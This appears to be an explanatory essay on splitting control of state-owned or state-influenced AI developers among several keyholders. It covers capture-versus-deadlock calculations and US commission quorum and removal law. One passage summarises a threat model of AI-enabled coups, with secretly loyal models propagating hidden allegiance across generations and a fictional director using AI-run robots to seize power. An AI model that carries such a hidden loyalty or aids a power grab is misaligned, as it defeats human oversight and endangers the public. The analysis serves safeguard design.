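# Multi-party and supermajority control of state-owned and state-influenced AI developers

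## Why divide control of a publicly held AI developer

A publicly held AI developer is a company or project that builds advanced AI systems and that a state owns, or in which a state holds shares or special rights. The term does not mean a publicly traded company. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, raised about $93.5 billion in its stock-market debut, according to EconoTimes' *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation* (2026). That sale made Anthropic a listed company without making the US government one of its owners.

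A state that holds shares or special rights in a company needs someone to cast its votes at shareholders' meetings, pick any directors it may name, and decide when to refuse permission for a merger or, in an AI developer, for a training run or the release of a model. A government can leave all of these decisions to one official, or make a rule requiring that official to get the agreement of others, such as an opposition party, a legislative committee or a board of outside trustees. A key is the power to withhold consent that a decision requires, by analogy with a vault that opens only when several people turn their keys together.

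### From Intel to OpenAI

In August 2025 the US government took 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* reports that the government converted grants under the CHIPS Act, which subsidises chip manufacturing in the United States, into shares at $20.47 each. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) puts the cost at $8.9 billion. By July 2026 Intel's shares had risen nearly 400 percent, though Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* notes that chip stocks in general had climbed over the same months.

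Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had by then been pitching a government stake in AI for more than a year. OpenAI's policy paper of April 2026 proposed a "public wealth fund", and on 2 June Senator Bernie Sanders announced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Fortune (2026) describes as a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI firms, payable in stock. A month later the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company, a stake worth about $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation from its March funding round. Altman wanted every leading US developer to put the same share of its equity into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend.

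"Offer" is a strong word for talks that the *Financial Times* called conceptual and early-stage, and no other developer had said it would take part. Microsoft and Meta executives had already rejected the idea in June, according to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes*, and Republican senators were also doubtful. According to the single unnamed source in The Standard's *Trump administration and Anthropic have not discussed the government taking a stake*, Anthropic and the administration had not discussed one. The CHIPS Act authorized the Intel purchase, but no comparable statute covers AI laboratories, so a deal with them would probably need an act of Congress.

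President Donald Trump discussed the matter again in an interview with *TIME* on 28 September 2026, summarised in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). He ruled out nationalising the leading laboratories, but when asked why the government did not take shares in them as it had in Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." It is unclear whether the talks had gone any further by December.

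Donations can share out a company's gains without giving the state a holding, so the question of who directs the company on the state's behalf does not arise. Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Elon Musk, SpaceX pledge major stock donations to active Trump Accounts* that on 25 November SpaceX pledged one of its shares to every active Trump Account, a federal savings account for children, and that Elon Musk promised to match the gift. Five days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that one of Anthropic's founders planned a large donation to the same programme.

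The administration's own plans raise the question of who would control the shares, though officials have mostly discussed them as plans about money. In June Bessent favoured using AI shares to seed Trump Accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund that a state owns. If the shares were spread across many children's accounts, it would be unclear who would vote them, or whether anyone would. A sovereign fund would concentrate the votes, giving whoever appointed its managers influence over every company in the portfolio.

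A state that owns part of a developer has a conflict of interest. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) gives the example of a 2 percent stake in a company worth $3 trillion. That stake would be worth $60 billion, which gives the government a strong reason to want the company to grow. The same government decides how strictly to review the models of the company and its rivals. An official who alone controlled both the stake and the reviews could treat the state's company leniently, or put pressure on its competitors, without anyone else's agreement.

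A government's power to direct a company depends less on the size of its holding than on the rights attached to it. A single special share can block decisions that five percent of the votes seldom could. The US government's golden share in the steelmaker US Steel carries vetoes over a list of company decisions, including moving production abroad, and the president holds all of them. This arrangement is quick, it cannot stall, and everyone knows whom to blame. But a person who wins, pressures or misleads that one office needs no one else's agreement. The argument for dividing control of an AI developer is that the damage from a misused veto might not stay limited, as it more or less does in a steel company.

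### What one controller could do with advanced AI

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a small group, or a single person, could use AI to seize a state, including an established democracy. So far, even dictators have needed soldiers to carry out their orders and civil servants to run their offices, and enough of them can stop a coup by refusing. AI that can do their work removes this dependence. The paper analyzes the resulting danger through three risk factors.

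One risk is AI that is openly loyal to the head of an institution, which can arise without a plot. Forethought imagines a military that buys AI-controlled robots during a crisis and has them trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict. In some circumstances, the robots will then follow an illegal order that human soldiers might have refused.

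Another risk is secret loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve its institution while working for somebody else. Today a developer's staff would probably notice an attempt to train such a system. Once AI does most of the research, a chief executive could tell the company's AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation would then build it into the next, and after a few rounds it could reach systems that an army buys. Outside auditors might miss it because they would have weaker AI than the developer or see too little of the training data and the model's internals.

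The remaining factor is exclusive access to AI that excels at strategy, hacking and weapons design. If everybody had such AI, rival groups could hold each other in check, but Forethought expects access to narrow. Rising costs and government centralisation would leave fewer projects at the frontier, and each project's leaders would keep the strongest models for themselves as AI replaced the researchers who now need to use them.

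The three can reinforce one another, and Forethought illustrates this with a fictional story about a publicly held developer. In 2030 the US government merges frontier AI development into one project and gives its director, Dr Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. Reeves replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Fearing that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, he has them build a secret loyalty to himself into every later model, and these models come to run the military's drones and tanks. When the president moves to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House. A golden share held by the president would have done little good, since the president would not have known there was anything to veto.

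A single national project makes each part of this easier, in Forethought's view. No rival developer has the skill to check the leading project's models, the project has no competitors pushing it to share its best systems, and one hidden flaw reaches every agency that uses them. Forethought also grants the case on the other side: centralising could slow a reckless race, free money for safety work and make it harder for foreign spies to steal a model. Its advice is to avoid centralising unless other risks require it, and to build any central project with the following safeguards:

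- as little centralisation as possible, with public-private partnership preferred to nationalisation, and several organisations free to sell access to the project's systems;
- oversight by several government bodies, including legislative committees and courts, and ideally by allied countries;
- formal rules on use, among them a ban on using the AI for the political gain of a person or party;
- checks and balances among the project's senior officials, so that no individual can decide too much alone.

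Forethought suggests that orders to large groups of autonomous weapons should need approval from several senior officials, perhaps with a judicial veto. It also wants contracts between developers and governments to let either side veto especially dangerous projects.

One objection is that a leader bent on seizing power would begin by scrapping the safeguards. Forethought accepts that this could happen, but argues that some safeguards are hard for a leader to remove alone, because other powerful people would lose by the change and would resist it. It also argues that many would-be usurpers are opportunists who act only if they see an opening. This seems right, but it depends on the other keyholders being willing to resist, which a written rule cannot guarantee.

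These arguments rest on reasoning about mechanisms, backed by scenarios, rather than on recorded events. Forethought says that the risk factors require AI well beyond what existed in April 2025. A 5 percent stake does not amount to a centralised project, and a government with small holdings in several competing developers would leave in place much of the rivalry that Forethought wants to keep. The analysis applies most to special rights, majority holdings and outright mergers. It applies to small stakes mainly because they could lead to those.

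Consent rules also work better against some of these dangers than others. They work fairly well against open loyalty, since one person cannot command a weapon that needs three approvals. They help with exclusive access if the approvers can use the models themselves, or at least see who does. They are weak on their own against secret loyalty, because five honest officials can all approve a model with a hidden allegiance that none of them can detect. Shared control therefore has to start earlier, during development. Forethought recommends that several people review all the code that goes into a model, that separate teams control separate stages of the work, and that outside auditors get deep access.

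### Keyholders, and how divided control fails

Control can be divided among political parties, branches of government or independent trustees. For parties, the law might reserve a seat on a commission for the opposition. Parties have good reason to watch each other, though they can also agree to divide the benefits among themselves. Branches of government share control when, say, a president's instruction to a company lapses unless a legislative committee approves it. That check weakens when one party controls both the presidency and the legislature. Independent trustees must vote shares or choose directors for a stated purpose, and do not profit from the shares themselves. Some companies have set up such bodies voluntarily, as Anthropic did with its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees' independence depends on who appoints them and who can dismiss them. Forethought's advice relies mostly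 on branches of government, but it also recommends that developers share information with legislators from all the major parties.

The arrangement can fail in several ways, whoever holds the keys. In capture, one person, party or interest gains enough keys to direct the body for its own ends. Reeves has all of them from the start. Another usurper might gain them one appointment at a time while the formal division of power stayed in place. In deadlock, the keyholders cannot reach the agreement the rule requires, so the default outcome takes effect. That may be harmless or dangerous. A stalled vote could keep a risky training run from starting, or keep anyone from stopping one already under way.

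Deniable influence, which people exercise outside recorded votes so that nobody can hold them to account, is harder to see. A commission may have balanced membership and full minutes while the decision that matters happens in a phone call.

Something close to this happened to OpenAI in June 2026. Six days before news of the stake talks broke, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, and Lutnick reportedly warned Altman not to release the model without prior approval, according to Tom's Hardware. The CNN report that NBC Palm Springs carried adds, citing an unnamed source, that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the launch to a small group of government-approved partners. The delay and the request are better sourced than the warning and the exact terms.

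The government owned no part of OpenAI at the time, and no board or shareholders' meeting had to vote. OpenAI could formally have refused, since developers submitted their models for review voluntarily, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* notes. But the Commerce Department, which Lutnick heads, had just imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic had disabled those models worldwide for most of June. OpenAI must have found it hard to treat a request from the same department as optional. The request may still have been sensible, because officials were reviewing new models for safety and national security, but outsiders have no recorded decision, with reasons and a name attached, by which to judge it.

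When a company goes along with an informal government request, a court has much less to review than it would after a formal action, and press reports may be the only account the public gets. The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, by contrast, was an official act that a court could examine. A federal judge struck it down in August 2026 and ruled that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights, as Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reports.

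A rule that covered only the state's votes as a shareholder would not have applied to the GPT-5.6 delay, however many keyholders had to consent. It might make such episodes more common, since an official who needs five consents to act formally has a stronger reason to ask the developer informally. To prevent that, the rule would have to cover requests as well as votes. It could, for instance, require officials to put any request to a developer in writing and send copies to the other keyholders.

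## How the number of required consents trades capture against deadlock

Any rule that divides control of an AI developer has to set a threshold, the number of keyholders who must agree before a decision takes effect. If the threshold is low, someone who wants to direct the company has few people to win over. Raising it reduces that risk but lets a few people block any decision, including ones the company ought to make. A short calculation shows how much reducing one risk increases the other.

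### Seven keyholders

Suppose a body has n keyholders and a decision needs the consent of k of them. Each keyholder has a probability p of being controlled by someone who wants to use the company for private ends, and a probability q of refusing a sound proposal out of caution, error or party interest. Assume for now that the keyholders are independent, so one keyholder's capture or refusal doesn't make another's more likely.

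Capture happens when at least k keyholders have fallen. Deadlock happens when at least n − k + 1 refuse, because fewer than k are then left to agree. With seven members and a threshold of five, for example, three refusals leave only four possible consents. The binomial formula gives both probabilities, with C(n, i) standing for the number of ways to pick i members out of n:

P(capture) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = k, …, n

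P(deadlock) = Σ C(n, j) qʲ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = n − k + 1, …, n

For seven keyholders, with p and q both set at 0.2, the results are:

| Consents required | Capture | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.5% | 14.8% |
| 6 of 7 | 0.04% | 42.3% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.001% | 79.0% |

The 0.2 is only an illustration, and nobody knows the true figure for a body that does not exist yet, so the pattern is more useful than the percentages. Each extra consent prevents fewer captured decisions than the last and blocks more sound ones. If attempts at capture and sound proposals come up equally often, moving from four votes to five is worthwhile when a captured decision does more than four times the damage of a blocked sound one. The damage must be more than 64 times as great to justify moving from five to six, and more than 1,024 times as great to justify moving from six to seven.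 A ratio of 64 is conceivable for a decision that could help someone seize a state, but absurd for approving the annual accounts.

### The costs of being overruled and of reaching agreement

The standard theory of such choices comes from *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They asked which voting rule a self-interested person would pick before knowing which side of future votes he or she would be on. The best rule minimizes the sum of external costs and decision-making costs. External costs are the losses the person expects from other people's decisions. They fall as more people have to agree, and they reach zero at unanimity, since nobody willingly consents to a loss. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, plus the value of good bargains that never happen. They rise as more people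 have to agree, and very steeply near unanimity.

If reaching agreement took no time or effort, unanimity would always be the best rule, as the two economists argue in their next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*. Because it does, the best rule depends on the decision. When a decision could destroy someone's property rights, that person will accept a lot of bargaining to keep a veto. Their example is zoning, where changing the permitted use of a plot may need the consent of nearly all the neighbouring owners. For most government business, a lower threshold works better. The argument gives no reason to single out 51 percent or to use one threshold for everything a body decides.

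Dougherty, Edward and Ragan (2013), in *The Value of Formalism*, replaced the smooth curves of 1962 with simulated votes. In one run, 100 voters belonged to three groups whose expected gains and losses from a proposal balanced out. A typical voter's expected loss stayed level for thresholds below 45 votes, dropped sharply between 45 and 55, and was close to zero above that. Unanimity therefore protected voters little more than a 60 percent rule did. Under high thresholds, a group that systematically misjudged proposals could also block some that would have left nobody worse off.

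Adding keyholders helps for the same reason. With 21 keyholders instead of seven, and the same 0.2 probability for each, a bare majority of 11 reduces the risks of capture and deadlock to about 0.1 percent each. On these figures, a legislator worried about both risks should add keyholders rather than change the threshold, but the gain depends entirely on the keyholders being independent of one another.

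### When keyholders fall together

Suppose that four of the seven keyholders belong to one party and follow its leadership, while the other three remain independent. Whoever wins over the leadership, again with probability 0.2, gets all four consents, and when the leadership refuses a proposal, all four refuse.

| Consents required | Capture with a bloc of four | Deadlock with a bloc of four |
|---|---|---|
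| 4 of 7 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 5 of 7 | 9.8% | 20.6% |
| 6 of 7 | 2.1% | 28.3% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.2% | 59.0% |

When four votes are required, seven keyholders now protect the company no better than one would. Even when five are required, capture is about 20 times as likely as it was with independent members. Changing the membership reduces the risk of capture more here than changing the threshold does. If an independent takes one of the party's four seats, the chance of capture with five required votes falls from 9.8 percent to 3.6 percent.

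Keyholders who depend on the same official for their jobs can be more likely to be captured together than keyholders who belong to the same party. If one official appoints all seven and can fire them at will, anyone who captures the official may capture them all. If the chance of that is only 5 percent, the chance of capture is still at least 5 percent no matter how many consents are required, while the chance of deadlock keeps rising as more are required. Who appoints and removes the keyholders can therefore matter more than how many there are.

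*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. The more veto players there are, and the further apart their preferences, the fewer changes they will all accept. Raising the voting threshold within a single body has a similar effect. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) gives the example of the European Union, where each government had held a veto in practice. After the governments adopted qualified-majority voting in 1987, they passed hundreds of measures and completed the single market within five years.

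A new veto player adds no check if its preferences lie between those of existing players, because it will accept anything they all accept. Tsebelis says the existing players "absorb" the new one. For example, a French president from the same party as the parliamentary majority adds no real check. François Mitterrand was a real check on a right-wing government when he refused to sign its ordinances, but the government passed the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. An AI developer's keyholders could face the same problem, since a veto over one kind of decision is weak if officials can get the same result another way.

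A simulation of an AI case also suggests that committee membership matters. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) models a 50-seat committee of model developers and citizens chosen by lot, which decides which principles go into the written "constitution" used to train a national AI model. A principle enters the document if at least half of the committee votes for it. When three quarters or more of the citizens were malicious, the outcome depended on the division of seats, even though the voting threshold stayed the same. When developers held none or a quarter of the seats, the median run produced a document made up almost entirely of harmful principles. When they held half the seats, 58 percent of the document was harmless, and when they held three quarters, all of it was.

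Beltoft and colleagues assume that the developers are honest, and this assumption determines much of their result. In a publicly held developer, the people the committee has to check may include the company's managers. The simulation supports reserving seats for trustworthy people but doesn't show how to identify them.

### Whom deadlock favours

Whether deadlock is bad depends on the default outcome. Clark Kerr, a president of the University of California, said that "the status quo is the only solution that cannot be vetoed." *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo* (Munger and Vanberg, 2021) quotes him and gives the example of five voters under a two-thirds rule, where a change needs four votes. If three voters want a change and two oppose it, the status quo stays, and it also stays if everyone switches sides. People who like the default outcome therefore need fewer allies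 than people who dislike it.

If a training run needs consent from five of seven keyholders to begin, any three can prevent it. But if the run continues until five vote to stop it, the same threshold lets any three keep it going.

Which outcome is the default also affects whom an outsider needs to bribe. *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (Rae, 1975) reproduces a passage from *Federalist 22* (1787) in which Alexander Hamilton, one of the framers of the US Constitution, attacks supermajority rules. He imagines the country fighting a war beside an ally that wants to prolong it. The ally would find it easier to block peace through "bribes and intrigues" under a supermajority rule than under a simple majority rule. Similarly, someone content with the default has to win over three keyholders when five of seven votes are required, but only one when all seven are. The basic model leaves out bribery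 to block decisions because its captured members never vote no. If they always vote no, and the rest still refuse sound proposals one time in five, each member has a 36 percent chance of refusing a sound proposal. The chance of deadlock when five votes are required then rises from 14.8 to 49 percent.

*Safe Voting* (2020) addresses the same problem in elections that fake voters can enter, where a threshold high enough to stop the fakes from passing changes also lets them block changes. In one example, three honest voters and two fakes vote on a change that needs more than 90 percent of the vote. The fakes can pass nothing unless every honest voter agrees, but if they vote no, it would take 19 honest supporters to outvote them.

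It therefore makes sense to set different thresholds for starting and stopping. Law & Liberty's *James Buchanan and Supermajority Rules* argues for high thresholds where special interests mostly push for action, as they do with public spending. Large training runs look similar, since managers, investors and government shareholders can all expect to gain from a more capable model. Stopping a run could require fewer votes than starting one. Vermeule's *Submajority Rules* (2005) collects cases in which a minority can force an action. For example, one fifth of the members present in either house of Congress can demand a recorded vote.

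With seven keyholders, a law could require five votes to start a run and three to pause it. Any group large enough to block the start could then also pause the run. If each member independently has the same 0.2 chance of being captured, a necessary pause would fail only 0.5 percent of the time, because at least five members would have to refuse it. However, there would be a 14.8 percent chance that at least three members are captured and could impose a pause for bad reasons.

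Thresholds below one half can also produce contradictory decisions. Dougherty and colleagues describe a body of 100 with a threshold of 40, where 43 members pass a measure and 45 then pass its repeal. A low threshold that works in only one direction avoids this problem. Four of the nine US Supreme Court justices can take up a case, and the others cannot use the same four-vote rule to undo that decision. Amar's *Interpreting Government Practices* points out that a majority of five can still dismiss the case at any time. A developer's board could similarly let three members pause a run and a majority lift the pause after a review. That would limit the effect of false alarms, though a captor who controlled a majority could also lift a justified pause.

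Inaction can also be risky. A security fix for a model that millions of people already use should not have to wait for five signatures. The law would need to specify which decisions each threshold governs and what happens to each decision if the deadline passes without enough consents.

Members can also bring about the default without openly opposing anything. *Absolute Voting Rules* (Vermeule, 2005) distinguishes rules that count only the votes cast from rules that count every seat. Suppose four of seven keyholders vote yes, one votes no and two stay away. The proposal passes if it needs two thirds of the votes cast, but fails if it needs five of the seven seats. Under the seat-counting rule, an absence works as a no vote, and the absent member can blame a scheduling conflict. Vermeule thinks this is sometimes useful, because it can shield members from interest groups that would punish an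 open vote. In a body meant to prevent deniable influence, the harm seems to outweigh that benefit. A quorum rule, which sets how many members must take part, gives members another way to block a proposal by staying away.

An attacker can even cause deadlock without holding a key. Beltoft and colleagues let their committee handle 20 items a round, and had some malicious citizens flood it with false claims that existing principles were in dispute. The backlog averaged 2,737 items, against 444 when attackers proposed harmful principles instead. Some of this was overload, since 465 items were still waiting at the end even with no malicious citizens. Tsebelis notes that when a political system cannot act, judges or bureaucrats may make the rules themselves. In a company, managers would probably do so.

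### Keyholders bargain

The model's biggest failure is that its keyholders judge each proposal alone and never make deals. In reality, other people would give something for a member's vote, and Buchanan and Tullock expected the amount to depend on the threshold. When a proposal needs only a few supporters, its backers can replace a member who asks for too much. When it needs nearly everyone, they can't, so each member can hold out for most of the gain. If six or seven votes were required, some refusals would be attempts to get more in return.

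Deals can also produce agreement that removes the check each party is meant to have on the other. In a six-member body where two parties hold three seats each and every decision needs four votes, neither party can act alone. If an outsider has a 0.2 probability of capturing each party as a bloc, and the two events are independent, the outsider captures the body only 4 percent of the time. But the parties can agree that one picks the chief executive, the other picks the head of safety testing, and each votes for the other's candidate. Every appointment then passes unanimously, without outside capture or deadlock, but each party runs its part of the company unchecked. Italians call this lottizzazione, a word closely associated with their state broadcaster, RAI.

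Buchanan and Tullock warned that their analysis fails where people can predict permanent coalitions. They assume that people choosing a voting rule will accept a fair one because they might be on either side of the next vote. Two parties with guaranteed seats know they will still have them next year, and each can trust the other to return a favour. Bargaining can help, since a compromise may be the only way out of a deadlock, but it is most dangerous when the body has many separate things to hand out, such as jobs, contracts or seats on subsidiaries' boards.

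A higher threshold does not solve this, because the two parties already have all six votes. Adding independents may help, depending on the voting rule. Millar-Sáez, Ormazábal and Astudillo (2026), in *Parliamentary Efficiency under Majority and Supermajority Rules*, simulated a parliament of 1,000 with two disciplined parties, the larger holding 55 percent of the party seats, and varied the number of independents drawn by lot. They scored each parliament by the share of proposals it passed, multiplied by the average social benefit of those proposals. Under simple majority, the score peaked at a moderate number of independents, about 163 by their formula, when the larger party needed some of their votes. Under a two-thirds rule, the score had no such peak. The smaller party could veto proposals when there were few independents, and beyond roughly 443 independents almost nothing passed.

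The legislators in this simulation do not trade votes either, so it probably makes the independents look more effective than they would be. If one independent joined the six-member body, the two parties would still have six of the seven votes. Only a unanimity rule would let the independent block a deal between the parties, and it would give every other member the same veto. A better rule would require the independent's consent by name for the most important decisions, regardless of how many other members agree.

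*Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (2025) gives a reason to choose that person for stubbornness. In its model, a lobbyist tries to persuade a committee to approve a policy that may be bad, and members can investigate the policy, though doing so takes effort. If a single member decides, the fewest bad policies pass when that member is the hardest to convince. However, the model's lobbyist can only persuade. If the independent decided alone, someone able to bribe, threaten or replace them would have to target only one person, so the other keyholders' consents would still be needed.

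## The US Federal Election Commission and other party-balanced commissions

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) is a six-member body that enforces the laws on money in US federal elections. Two parties hold three seats each, the maximum for any party. Every important decision needs four votes, including opening an investigation, finding a violation and issuing a rule.

The threshold is one vote higher than the cap on a party's seats, which kept the outsider's chance of capture at 4 percent in the earlier example. But if each party votes as a bloc and independently refuses a sound proposal 20 percent of the time, at least one will refuse 36 percent of the time, so the FEC's low risk of capture comes with a high risk of deadlock.

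Most party-balanced commissions give the minority much less power than the FEC does. *Partisan Balance With Bite* (Feinstein and Hemel, 2018) describes dozens of federal agencies where one party may hold a simple majority of the seats but no more. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and consumer fraud, has five seats, and no more than three may go to one party. Its majority can outvote the minority on everything. Minority members can still read the files, argue and publish dissents that may alert outsiders to misconduct.

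### Two readings of a 3–3 vote

When the FEC splits evenly, the default outcome stands, and for a campaign accused of breaking the law the default is that nothing happens.

Critics call this a failure to enforce the law. Congress banned certain conduct, yet the case ended even though three commissioners were ready to pursue it. This benefits candidates and parties, whose allies sit on the commission. A campaign lawyer who expects a split can tell a client that a doubtful practice carries little risk. If enough lawyers give that advice, the practice spreads and the law has effectively changed without a vote in Congress.

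Defenders argue that a commission controlled by one party could investigate the other party's candidates in the middle of a campaign, and that news of an investigation might hurt a candidate who had done nothing wrong. Under the four-vote rule, nobody faces a penalty unless at least one commissioner from outside the accusing party agrees. On this view, a 3–3 vote often shows that the rule is protecting people as intended, even though some cases are lost as a result.

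The number of split votes can't settle the argument, since splits would occur under either reading. How each commissioner votes is more informative. If commissioners regularly vote to pursue the other party's candidates and spare their own, the rule is blocking partisan cases, along with some good ones. If the same three commissioners refuse to proceed whichever party's candidate is accused, they disagree with their colleagues about how far the law should reach, and the rule lets them prevail every time without a majority.

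A low number of split votes would not prove that a commission was working well either, since two parties that had agreed to leave each other alone would vote unanimously to dismiss complaints.

### Whether opposition seats go to real opponents

A president can satisfy a party cap by appointing members of the other party who share the president's views. A Democratic president who has appointed as many Democrats as the cap allows could choose a liberal Republican, and a Republican president could choose a conservative Democrat. Many scholars of administrative law therefore doubted that the caps had much effect on commissioners' views.

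Feinstein and Hemel found that party caps do make a difference. Their preferred explanation is partisan sorting, meaning that ideology and party membership have become more closely linked. They argue that appointees from outside the president's party have therefore become more likely to share their own party's views than the president's. A president looking for a liberal Republican, for example, now has few to choose from. On this explanation, polarisation has widened the range of opinion on commissions with party caps. Feinstein and Hemel considered several explanations and describe their results as consistent with this one, but they do not show that sorting caused the change.

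The same sorting has a drawback at a body like the FEC. Real opponents make better watchdogs, but they are also more likely to split 3–3, and a law that reserves seats for the opposition can't easily bring better oversight without also bringing more deadlocks.

The finding also covers only people whom presidents appointed. It is no safeguard against a president who leaves the opposition's seats empty or dismisses the people in them.

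A commission's chair can have more power than the other members even when all their votes are equal. *Commission Quorums* (Bednar and Phillips, 2026), drawing on Phillips's earlier study of commission chairs, explains that chairs often have more administrative responsibility than their colleagues and can use it to shape the agenda. If a proposal never reaches the agenda, there is no recorded vote to criticise. Congress originally let the FTC's commissioners elect their own chair, but the president now chooses one of them. On the first day of his second term, Donald Trump gave the post to a Republican, although Democrats still held three of the five seats.

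### Empty seats

A party cap limits how many seats one party can hold on a commission, but it does not require the president to appoint anyone. A five-seat commission with a cap of three would still comply if it had two Republicans and three vacancies.

Deadlines do little to change this. Bednar and Phillips examined 76 federal commissions and found only four with a time limit on vacancies. The law governing the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, for instance, gives the president 180 days to nominate a replacement or send the Senate an explanation and a plan. None of the four limits can be meaningfully enforced. The Senate can also leave a nominee waiting. The president can name a temporary official to head an ordinary agency but, with few exceptions, cannot name one to fill a commissioner's seat.

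A commission's quorum determines what it may do when seats are vacant. Under the common-law rule that judges developed for councils and company boards, a quorum is a majority of all seats, including vacant ones, and a majority of the members present decides. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, has five seats and a quorum of three, so two commissioners can decide for the whole body if only three attend. Rules like the FEC's prevent this by basing the number of votes required on all seats, including any that are vacant.

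Congress often doesn't set quorum or voting rules for commissions. Bednar and Phillips found no quorum rule in the statutes of 35 of the 76 commissions, and found voting rules in the statutes of only 22. Courts have generally let commissions set their own rules when the statute has none. In 1996 a federal appeals court upheld a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that lowers the quorum when fewer than three members remain. Commissions have less freedom when Congress has set a minimum number of members. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that two members of the National Labor Relations Board, which settles disputes between employers and unions, could not exercise the board's powers because its statute required three.

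The difference became important in 2025, when resignations and dismissals emptied many seats at once.

| Commission | Rule on taking part or voting | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Election Commission | Four votes needed for major decisions | Lost its quorum on 30 April after a resignation |
| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | Quorum of three | Lost its quorum in January when Trump removed two of the remaining four members |
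| Consumer Product Safety Commission | Quorum of three, but two can act for six months after a vacancy leaves only two | Trump removed three of five members in May, and the other two could carry on for a time |
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission | Quorum shrinks with the number in office | Four of five members resigned, and the rules allowed the last one to act alone |
| National Credit Union Administration | The agency reads its statute as letting one member form a quorum | Trump removed all but one member, who kept the board's powers |

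Without a quorum, the FEC could not decide the outcome of investigations, cite campaign committees for violations or issue advice to candidates. It still lacked a quorum on 7 October 2025, when Bednar and Phillips's survey ended. Any vacancy weakens such a commission even before it loses its quorum. With five members in office, two can block a decision that needs four votes, and with four members, one can.

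An empty seat can therefore cause deadlock if the number of votes needed to act is fixed, or let one party or one person control the whole commission if the quorum shrinks as seats empty. A party cap does not prevent the second failure, so it needs to be combined with a fixed vote requirement that is higher than the number of seats one party may hold.

Bednar and Phillips list 15 commissions that went without a quorum for at least a month between January and October 2025. Three of them had already lacked one under earlier presidents. Removals were the immediate cause for eight of the commissions, including the Tennessee Valley Authority. The Authority is a federally owned electricity company, so it resembles a publicly held AI developer more closely than the regulators do.

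The Merit Systems Protection Board shows how a president can gain from such a stoppage. Federal employees who think the government fired them unlawfully must take their cases to this three-member board. In March 2025 it lost its quorum after one member retired and Trump removed another, while his administration was dismissing thousands of federal workers. When the board had earlier lacked a quorum, from 2017 to 2022, a federal appeals court ruled that employees still had to go through it before they could sue. So a president could dismiss workers and also remove a member whose vote the board needed to hear their appeals.

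Minority members of a commission can also try to block action by resigning to break its quorum. During Trump's first term, there were rumours that the only Democrat on the Federal Communications Commission would do this to stop Republicans from repealing internet rules.

Some decisions of the Federal Reserve's board need five votes out of seven. When fewer than five governors are in office, they can make those decisions by unanimous vote. This lets the board keep working through a run of vacancies, but it protects the minority only while at least one of the minority's members is still in office.

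### Why the Supreme Court let the president fire FTC commissioners

For-cause removal rules kept opposition members in their seats for 90 years by letting the president dismiss them only for stated faults. Bednar and Phillips found such protection in the statutes of 27 of the 76 commissions they studied. The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) ended this protection at the FTC and put it in doubt almost everywhere else.

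In early 2025 the FTC's former Democratic chair resigned, as is customary after a change of president, leaving two Democrats and two Republicans. In March, Trump fired both Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their continued service did not fit his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the only grounds for removal the statute allowed. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a unanimous 1935 decision that had upheld this protection for FTC commissioners.

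On 29 June 2026 the justices ruled against her, six to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss the officials who exercise it for him. The FTC issues binding rules, judges cases within the agency and sues companies for penalties, and Roberts classed all of these powers as executive. The 1935 decision had described the agency's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts found that description untenable and overruled what was left of the decision.

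Part of Roberts's argument counts against divided control in general. Many early American states had governors who could act only with the consent of a council, and the framers of the Constitution thought them too weak. A single president would also make it clear to voters whom to blame. Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that several executives sharing power tend to "conceal faults and destroy responsibility." Anyone who favours consent rules because they might expose deniable influence has to answer this objection, since shared responsibility can also help people hide their influence.

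Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the Constitution leaves the question to Congress and the president. Since 1887, Congress and more than a dozen presidents had repeatedly agreed to create commissions with this protection. She also thought the other safeguards would fail without it, because a president can evade a rule on bipartisan membership by firing everyone from the other party, and can cut short a seven-year term at will. She gave the example of the FTC itself, which by then had only two commissioners, and added that enough dismissals could reduce a commission to its chair.

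The dissent seems plainly right about the mechanics, and the majority did not need to deny it. Roberts replied that a president should not have to work through people he cannot trust. He also doubted that protected officials are free of politics, arguing that insulating them from the president often makes them more dependent on Congress.

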